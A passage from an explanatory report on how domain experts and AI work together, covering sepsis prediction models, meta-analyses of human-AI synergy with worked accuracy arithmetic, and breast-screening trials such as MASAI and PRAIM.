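Even so, the department kept exploring three of the five. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so some errors were tolerable. The future of the two breast tools was less clear, since the managers could not tell what benefit would justify the risk.

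Experts helped make several of these tools, mostly by supplying labels. The study is good evidence that having well-qualified labellers does not guarantee that a tool will work elsewhere. It does not test whether the tools would have done better if radiologists had also chosen the inputs and the target.

### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis can damage organs and kill within days, and early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that looks for signs of it in patients' records. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital, is a well-documented case of clinicians helping to build such a system. They proposed it in 2015, after earlier alerts had exhausted staff without improving results for patients.

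Clinicians chose the measurements, thresholds and time windows that defined a case of sepsis. According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, a test of the model on Duke's records, a patient had to have at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, an order for a blood culture and evidence of a failing organ. Clinical leaders mainly wanted a high proportion of the model's alerts to be correct. They did not mind if nobody could explain an individual score, because the treatment is much the same whatever has caused the sepsis.

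Nurses and doctors had at least as much influence on what happened after an alert. The team sent alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses because emergency staff already received too many alerts. It agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and set the alert threshold accordingly. Clinical leaders then checked the threshold against 50 cases. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who must confirm the diagnosis before the patient goes on the treatment list. After the launch in November 2018, the rapid response nurses began calling the bedside nurse directly instead of relaying messages through a charge nurse.

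Of these decisions, only the definition of sepsis and the choice of inputs could affect the AUC. Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms but leaves the AUC unchanged, and the phone calls affect only whether anyone acts on a correct warning.

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in 2019. Valan, Prakash and colleagues later tested the model on 205,005 past emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. The test was not run by outsiders. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows that most of its authors worked at Duke's innovation institute or at a company called Cohere Med. The test also relied on old records, and Weissman, a researcher quoted by STAT News in *This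 Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), warned that the data sources are "totally different" when a hospital feeds in live information.

The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, came from Epic, the vendor whose electronic records software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and offered it to its customers. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

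*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

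Much of the gap came from what the model was trained to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, and Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

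The first Epic model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, so Michigan's figure was not typical of all of them. Outside evaluations have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Researchers who compared nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, as the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

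In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. It replaced the simple regression with a more flexible kind of model and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and the new one did better at all four.

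| System and test | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, as Epic reported it | 0.76–0.83 | University of Michigan |
| Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | University of Michigan |
| Epic version 1, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | Wong and colleagues |
| Epic version 2, same patients | 0.82–0.92 | Wong and colleagues |
| Sepsis Watch, four Summa sites, 2020–2021 | 0.91–0.96 | Valan and colleagues |

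False alarms remain common. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would start within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

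The gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Summa's 0.91 to 0.96 does not show that Duke's clinicians made its model more accurate. The two tests used different patients, and Duke's model was also a more sophisticated kind that had learned from Duke's own records. The Michigan researchers had no stake in Epic's product, whereas Sepsis Watch's developers helped test it at Summa. We also can't tell from these figures how much clinicians helped build Epic's model, so it can't be treated as a system built without them.

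Measured accuracy depends heavily on which patients a model is tested on. Version 2 of Epic's model had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92 at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, but only 0.82 and 0.85 at the other two health systems, where more of it began later in the stay. Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch in emergency departments, so its results are more comparable with those from Emory and MetroHealth, where its lead over Epic's model is small.

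Comparing Epic's two versions is more informative because the patients were the same. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first version was weak because it used antibiotics as inputs, its labels were not clinical, and it did not transfer well between hospitals. Sepsis Watch also uses antibiotics as an input, however, so that choice alone does not make a model weak. Epic changed the target, the type of model and the training data together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The better target plausibly accounts for part of the gain, and choosing one requires clinical knowledge. It may not require clinicians on the development team, since Epic could use a published definition that specialists had already agreed on, while Duke had its own staff work one out.

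Even the improved targets depend partly on what doctors do. Duke's definition required an order for a blood culture, and the one Wong and colleagues used required both a culture and antibiotics. If no doctor suspected a patient's sepsis, the patient does not count as a case under either definition, so a high AUC cannot show that a system finds such patients.

Higher accuracy also does not show that patients benefit. Before Sepsis Watch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department received antibiotics and both recommended tests within three hours. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare that figure with the one after the launch. Duke introduced the model, the nurses' calls and the staff training together, so the comparison could show that the whole programme helped, but not that clinicians' part in building the model was the reason.

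### When the experts have the technical skills

Experts can also bring their knowledge into AI work by learning the technical side, so that one person can see a problem and adjust the tool without waiting for a separate team. Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, looked for signs that companies gain from this. In a collection of US job advertisements, only a third of those that asked for AI or data science skills by 2016 were for IT jobs, so employers had already begun to look for experts with technical skills.

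Tambe's main test used online career profiles of staff at large public companies, with 7,198 yearly observations from 2015 to 2021. As a stand-in for a company's investment in algorithms, A, Tambe counted the AI and data science skills that its IT staff listed. A second measure, φ, was the share of people with such skills in occupations that require both deep domain knowledge and a lot of decision-making. Tambe expressed φ in standard deviations from the average company. In simplified form, the model for a company's market value, V, is:

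log V = a · log A + b · φ + c · (φ × log A) + controls

The controls include the company's assets, number of employees, general IT investment and industry. Tambe found that c was positive, meaning that investment in algorithms goes with a larger increase in market value at companies where more of the experts have technical skills. Tambe estimated that investors valued these investments 15% more highly at a company one standard deviation above the average on φ.

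The pattern did not appear when Tambe replaced AI investment with investment in networks, or experts' AI skills with cloud computing skills. That makes it less likely that the result simply reflects companies that are good at technology in general. The pattern was stronger in larger companies, where consulting a separate technical team probably takes longer.

But the effect disappeared when Tambe compared each company only with itself in other years. Tambe suggests that seven years may be too short for most companies to change much, or that building up these skills is slow and costly. The companies with skilled experts may also have been better managed all along, or valuable companies may have been able to afford to hire them. In the early years the most valuable companies did have the highest φ, though the others later caught up.

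Market value is also a poor measure of a system's accuracy, because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn. A marketing manager who lists machine learning on a career profile may never have helped to build a model. Tambe could not tell whether people had deep technical skill or just enough to talk to developers, which matters to a company deciding how much to teach its experts.

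## Does an expert with AI do better than either alone?

In experiments, on average, people do better work with AI than without it (augmentation), but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone (no synergy). The same three researchers found this in 2024 and again in 2026, using almost entirely different sets of experiments. Results vary widely, and whether a given pair achieves synergy depends mostly on how often the person chooses correctly between her own answer and the AI's when they disagree.

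### The 2026 meta-analysis

The newer meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, statistically pools 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Each result is an effect size called Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

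People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. To look for synergy, the researchers compared the combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in the same experiment. They could do this for only 171 of the effect sizes, because most experimenters had not tested the AI by itself. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

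The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. More than nine in ten of the results do not show whether the person was needed at all. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that someone whose AI is more accurate than she is can improve simply by accepting everything it suggests. When the AI is more accurate, doing better than the unaided person is therefore an easy test to pass.

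AI agents did nearly all the work of the meta-analysis. The researchers gave them 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations forwards and backwards from every paper they accepted, which brought the total to 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers, then extracted their data. To qualify, a paper had to be a peer-reviewed experiment in English that used a real generative AI system and measured people's performance with and without it. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the totals will change. The figures here are from 26 October 2026.

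The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves as a "sanity check". They also had a model from a different company re-examine 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. That is reassuring, but a sample of 30 could contain no errors even if nearly a tenth of all the papers had them, and two models can make the same mistake.

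The direction of the synergy result is more certain than its size. Leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that had tested the AI alone shrank g from −0.35 to −0.20. Results also vary between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular workplace. The average also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, which employers value differently. The augmentation result has a further weakness, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard method for estimating missing studies estimated that none were missing.

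Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with better or worse results. People gained more from AI when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. They also gained more when the AI explained its answers. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for small paid tasks, gained less than other participants. Dividing the labour between the human and the AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy.

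These findings are exploratory because the researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Among ten irrelevant features, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck. Features also tend to occur together. An experimenter who divides the labour has probably chosen a task in which the human and the AI are good at different things, and that choice could explain the better result.

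### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older AI that classifies or predicts. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

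| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against human alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| AI stronger alone | Larger gains over the human | Larger gains over the human |
| Human stronger alone | Combination beat both, g = 0.46 | No wide margin over the human |
| Type of task | Synergy −0.27 for decisions, 0.19 for creation | No such difference in synergy reported |
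| Division of labour | No significant difference | More augmentation and synergy |
| AI explains its answers | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| Crowdworkers | No significant difference | Smaller gains |

Both main results recurred, although the AI had changed a great deal in between. The more hopeful findings of 2024 did not clearly recur. One was an average synergy of 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, as opposed to choosing between set options. The researchers thought creation suited teams because it mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, which the AI can take over. But the average came from only 34 effect sizes, and the interval around it included zero. Another finding was that average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. An average of −0.35 for generative AI suggests that this rise did not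 continue.

The third concerned people who were better than their AI. In 2024, such people working with AI did better than either partner alone. Augmentation and synergy are the same test in this case, because both compare the combined result with the person working alone. In 2026, people did much better with AI than alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of the 2024 study, describes three experiments on dividing labour between people and AI, which were the only evidence on the subject in 2024. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built a model that classified images and also predicted how confident a person would be about each one. It kept the images it was more confident about than the person would be and passed on the rest. Together they classified 84% correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and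 75% for the AI alone. Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give feedback on the features an AI used to assess a patient, after which the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people writing alone. Dividing the labour therefore does not guarantee a better result, for example when people have to edit a weak draft.

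A negative synergy score means that the combination did worse than the better partner, but it may still have done better than the weaker one. In the 2024 data, it beat the weaker partner by g = 1.14. It was also somewhat better than the AI alone on average, though the interval just included zero. The combination can beat the AI on average and still have a negative synergy score because the AI is the stronger partner in some experiments and the human in others. Suppose the human scores 70 and the AI 90 in one experiment, these scores are reversed in another, and the combination scores 85 in both. The combination then averages 85 and each partner averages 80, but the better partner in each experiment scores 90.

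A company that doesn't know whether its expert or its AI is better would do well to combine them, but if it knows and wants only accuracy, it would do better to use the stronger one alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommended randomised comparisons of the expert alone, the AI alone and the two together.

### The arithmetic of disputed cases

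If the team always accepts an answer on which the human and the AI agree, its accuracy T is:

T = P(both right) + q × P(exactly one right)

Here P(both right) is the share of cases that the human and the AI both get right, P(exactly one right) is the share that only one of them gets right (the disputed cases), and q is the share of disputed cases that the human settles correctly. The doctor in the first section settled 13 of 20 disputed cases correctly, so q was 0.65 and T was 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.88.

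The 2024 meta-analysis highlighted two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

Participants judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Assume, for illustration, that the errors of the two are independent:

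- Both are right in 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.40 of cases.
- Only the AI is right in 0.45 × 0.73 = 0.33.
- Only the human is right in 0.55 × 0.27 = 0.15.

Exactly one of the two, the participant or the AI, is therefore right in 0.48 of cases. Solving 0.69 = 0.40 + q × 0.48 gives a q of about 0.60, so participants ended up with the right answer in about 60% of these cases. The AI was right in 69% of them (0.33 / 0.48). Participants would have matched the AI's accuracy by always siding with it, so their own judgement made the result worse.

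In the bird task, participants scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The human and the AI were both right in 59% of cases, and exactly one was right in 36%. This gives a q, the share of that 36% in which the team settled on the right answer, of about 0.86. A q of 0.61 would have been enough to match the better partner, which this time was the human.

People and AI often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. This changes the values of q but not the conclusion. A team that leaves agreed answers alone beats the AI exactly when it settles more disputed cases correctly than the AI would by itself. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved an equivalent rule without assuming independence. They showed that such a team achieves synergy if and only if, when the two disagree, the human is right more often than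 wrong in the cases where the final decision sides with the human, and the AI is right more often than wrong in the cases where it sides with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people chose so much better with birds than with reviews because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiment supports this only in part. Cabrera and colleagues used a mock AI with answers fixed in advance. It got 22 of each participant's 30 items right, and seven of its eight mistakes fell in two groups of five items. Some participants saw a warning on those ten items about how unreliable the AI was there. The reported differences imply that the 69% and 90% figures come from participants who saw the warnings.

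Participants who were not warned where the AI was weak did worse on one pair of similar woodpeckers than people who had no AI. They could tell the birds apart, but without the warnings they accepted the AI's wrong answer.

The warnings were not enough with hotel reviews either. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a person with no skill at judging reviews could have got 26 of the 30 right (87%) by reversing the AI's answer wherever a warning appeared and accepting it everywhere else. Participants who saw the warnings scored 69%. Cabrera and colleagues think these participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when it was probably wrong.

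Another, simpler reason why combinations do better when the human is the stronger partner is that the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. A person who ignores the AI completely will match the better partner if she is the stronger of the two, but will fall short by the whole difference between them if she is the weaker. This is true even if she is equally good at knowing when to trust the AI in both cases.

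### When the AI is much stronger

Suppose an expert is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the AI in 95, again with independent errors. In 32 cases, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in 28.5 of these and the expert in 3.5. To do better than the AI alone, the expert must choose the right answer in more than 89% of these 32 cases.

If she settles disputed cases as well as the bird participants did (q = 0.86), the two together score 94, which is 24 points more than she scores alone and 1 point less than the AI scores alone. Even with perfect judgement, she could raise the total only to 98.5. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she needs to settle about 98% of disputed cases correctly just to match its score, and she can add at most 0.7 points.

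Assuming that the expert's errors are independent of the AI's may understate what she can add, because the AI's mistakes might be cases that any expert finds easy. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and she knows the answer to all five that it gets wrong. If there are another 30 cases where only the AI is right, they disagree in 35, and she still has to settle more than 30 of those correctly, or about 86%, to do better than the AI alone.

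In the first example, she needs to settle only 11% correctly to improve on her unaided score. A stronger AI therefore makes augmentation easier and synergy harder. This fits the 2024 figures: when the AI was stronger than the human, the combination beat the human alone by g = 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by g = 0.54. As AI improves, an organisation that has an expert review every case should expect her to look more productive but add less accuracy.

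Leaving the choice to a formula does not guarantee synergy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts of new ventures' success with the actual outcomes. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other human-model pairing it examined. Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one generally made the forecasts worse. The humans and models forecast separately, so the results do not show how they would have performed together.

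People can still improve on the results of a capable model. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with advice from a language model, which had itself received the recommendation of a standard inventory algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 of the better alternative. The two alternatives were the language model with the algorithm and a person with the algorithm, so people working without the language model still had some help from software.

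Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the expert's few corrections prevent the most serious errors, such as a missed tumour, a hospital may want her in the process even though she slightly lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are, but most of the experiments they pooled did not use such measures.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

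Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic, because participants who never find out whether their decisions were right have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind that result described experiments with outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after making their decisions. A typical participant handled about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice.

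They then compared average synergy with and without feedback:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows show the largest difference. An explanation tells the participant why the AI gave its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that made a review look fake. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. Otherwise, a persuasive explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. This would also explain why explanations made no difference on average in 2024, since the helpful and harmful effects would partly cancel out.

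The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. None of the experimenters randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so papers with feedback differ from papers without it in many other ways, including the task, the AI and the participants. Feedback is also easiest to provide when a task has a clear answer, and people may choose better on such tasks anyway. Berger and colleagues added the moderators from the 2024 analysis to their model one at a time, and the association with feedback stayed in the same direction. Unrecorded differences, or several differences acting together, could still explain it.

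The most hopeful estimate, 0.30, is also weakly supported, because its interval includes zero and its 24 effect sizes come from only four papers. On the other hand, most papers report only averages over a whole session, which include the cases participants handled before they had learned anything. In three datasets with results for each case, participants learned to follow the AI when it was the better of the two, if they had informative signals to learn from. An experiment that randomly assigned feedback and measured only the later cases would resolve much of the disagreement.

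At work, whether and how soon people get feedback on their decisions depends on the job. Weave's stock allocators could get it within a week, but recruiters never find out how the candidates they reject would have performed, so they may work with the same software for years and learn little about when to trust it.

### From crowdworkers to experts

All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, and 164 of them came from experiments with crowdworkers. A survey cited in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) found that experts rarely take part in such research, even when the task is medical or legal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how far people rely on AI, found that a third of the experiments used a simulated system rather than a real one.

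Experts differ from crowdworkers in ways that could raise or lower synergy. They know more, which lowers the share of disputed cases they must get right to beat a stronger AI. But they also have established routines and confidence in their own judgement. According to the study of designers, novices often rely heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it even when this makes their decisions worse. In the 2024 data, average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. This compares different experiments, but it gives no reason to expect expertise alone to produce synergy.

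Better evidence comes from seven experiments with clinicians that Campagner and colleagues re-examined. The clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Because the researchers counted every combination of right and wrong answers, q can be calculated without assuming independent errors. Four of the seven experiments appear here beside the two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues.

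| Task and participants | Human | AI | Together | q | q needed for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, crowdworkers | 55% | 73% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Birds, crowdworkers | 81% | 73% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Knee scans, radiologists | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Heart tracings, medical professionals | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bleeding in endoscopy videos, medical professionals | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
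| Bowel lesions, endoscopists | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Clinicians working with AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven experiments. In all three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than both the clinicians and the combination. Trained professionals thus showed much the same pattern as the mixed participants in the 2024 analysis.

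In Campagner and colleagues' counts for all four failures, clinicians who started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they switched to the AI's correct one. The radiologists reading knee scans were wrong while the AI was right in 284 cases, and changed their minds in only 46. They kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts suggest a different explanation. The radiologists' main problem was that they relied too little on the AI, although experts in other settings rely on it too much, for reasons that need separate treatment.

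Even these experiments differ from ordinary practice. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, and the clinicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. They also judged selected cases without being responsible for a patient, whereas medical trials test AI in routine care.

Measuring accuracy on short, separate questions may also not capture what expertise contributes to longer work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers asked 20 professionals to think aloud while they analysed data with an AI agent. Experts broke the plan into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices tended to accept it. Expertise had less effect on whether the finished analysis looked complete than on whether it was valid and the person could defend it. An employer who checks only that the analysis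 is finished would see little difference between the two groups.

A hospital or bank therefore cannot use the average of −0.35 to predict how its own experts will do. The average does make synergy a poor default assumption, especially where the AI is more accurate than the expert. An organisation can measure its own q if it records the expert's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer once it is known. Many organisations keep only the final decision, so they cannot tell whether the expert corrected the AI or agreed with it.

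## What do medical trials show about dividing work between doctors and AI?

Medicine has the best evidence on how experts perform with AI in their ordinary work, because hospitals can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI and often find out later who was ill. The clearest gains come from breast screening, where software helps decide how many radiologists look at each scan. Giving a single doctor the AI's opinion has worked less reliably, and few trials of either arrangement have measured whether patients were healthier as a result.

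### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second sometimes catches a cancer that the first missed. This is a lot of work for few cancers (about 5 per 1,000 women screened in southwest Sweden), and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

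Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. A program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans got each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies, scans that scored 10 had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists saw these marks only after reading the scan without them. They could see the risk score throughout and were told to call back any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

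The software therefore never cleared a scan by itself. If nine-tenths of scans get one reading and a tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The interim report, on the first 80,033 women, found 44.3% fewer readings with AI (46,345, compared with 83,231 without it), counting the meetings at which radiologists discuss difficult scans. The saving in time may have been smaller, because the scans that got only one reading were mostly the easy ones.

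*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts of cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
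| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear scan, before the next screening or within two years. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so they were the trial's main outcome. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that reading with AI would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly succeeded.

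Sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening found, did rise significantly. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%, because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI. Only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Chance aside, most of the other 65 would presumably have stayed hidden for longer than two years. Some of them would have become dangerous, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman. Doctors call finding these overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

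The kinds of cancer found give some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and about half of these were of the highest grade. The next screening rounds should help show whether AI mainly brought diagnoses forward. If it did, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

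All the scans in MASAI came from one brand of mammography machine and were read at a single centre by 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial introduced the sorting and the marks together, so its results can't show which of them raised detection. MASAI shows augmentation, with fewer readings than before, but it could not test for synergy because no scan got a verdict from the software alone.

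### Germany's radiologists choose for themselves

PRAIM, a study in Germany's national screening programme, covered far more places. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites, read by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each scan independently, as is standard in Germany, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman.

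The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 57% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that it rated most suspicious. The radiologist gave her own verdict on these scans first, and the software alerted her only if she saw nothing wrong, showing her where to look again.

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Both groups recalled about the same share of women. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of these cases, where 204 of the women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on scans that the software had tagged as normal.

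However, the study did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each scan, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist. Some read all the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software made it easier to share annotations at the conference. The comparison group therefore had a larger share of suspicious scans, which raised the cancer detection rate for radiologists without AI. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of only 8%.

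Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated how likely each set of readers was to use the AI viewer for a scan with a given tag, then gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a comparison that should have shown no effect, and found almost none.

The design supports the claim that radiologists can use such software in many ordinary screening centres without recalling more women. MASAI could not show this because it had a single reading centre. The design provides weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, since more than half of the estimated gain appears only after weighting. If radiologists also chose the viewer because of something they noticed in the scan, the weighting would not remove that bias. Vara also employed some of the researchers.

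Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in Eisemann and colleagues' study than in Sweden. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. The study had no data yet on interval cancers.

### Replacing a radiologist

AI can also replace one of the two readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI read the same women's scans, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists (95% confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more).

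When the AI read scans without either radiologist, people still discussed the suspicious ones, because, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, scans above the AI's risk threshold went to a consensus conference. The trial is still rare in measuring what the software adds when nobody else does the first reading, and the result is close to what two specialists add. Replacing a reader in this way mainly saves radiologists' time.

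PRAIM's researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The software alone would have cleared more than half of the women. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But this is a calculation from records, and a screening programme that worked this way would miss the few cancers radiologists now find on those scans.

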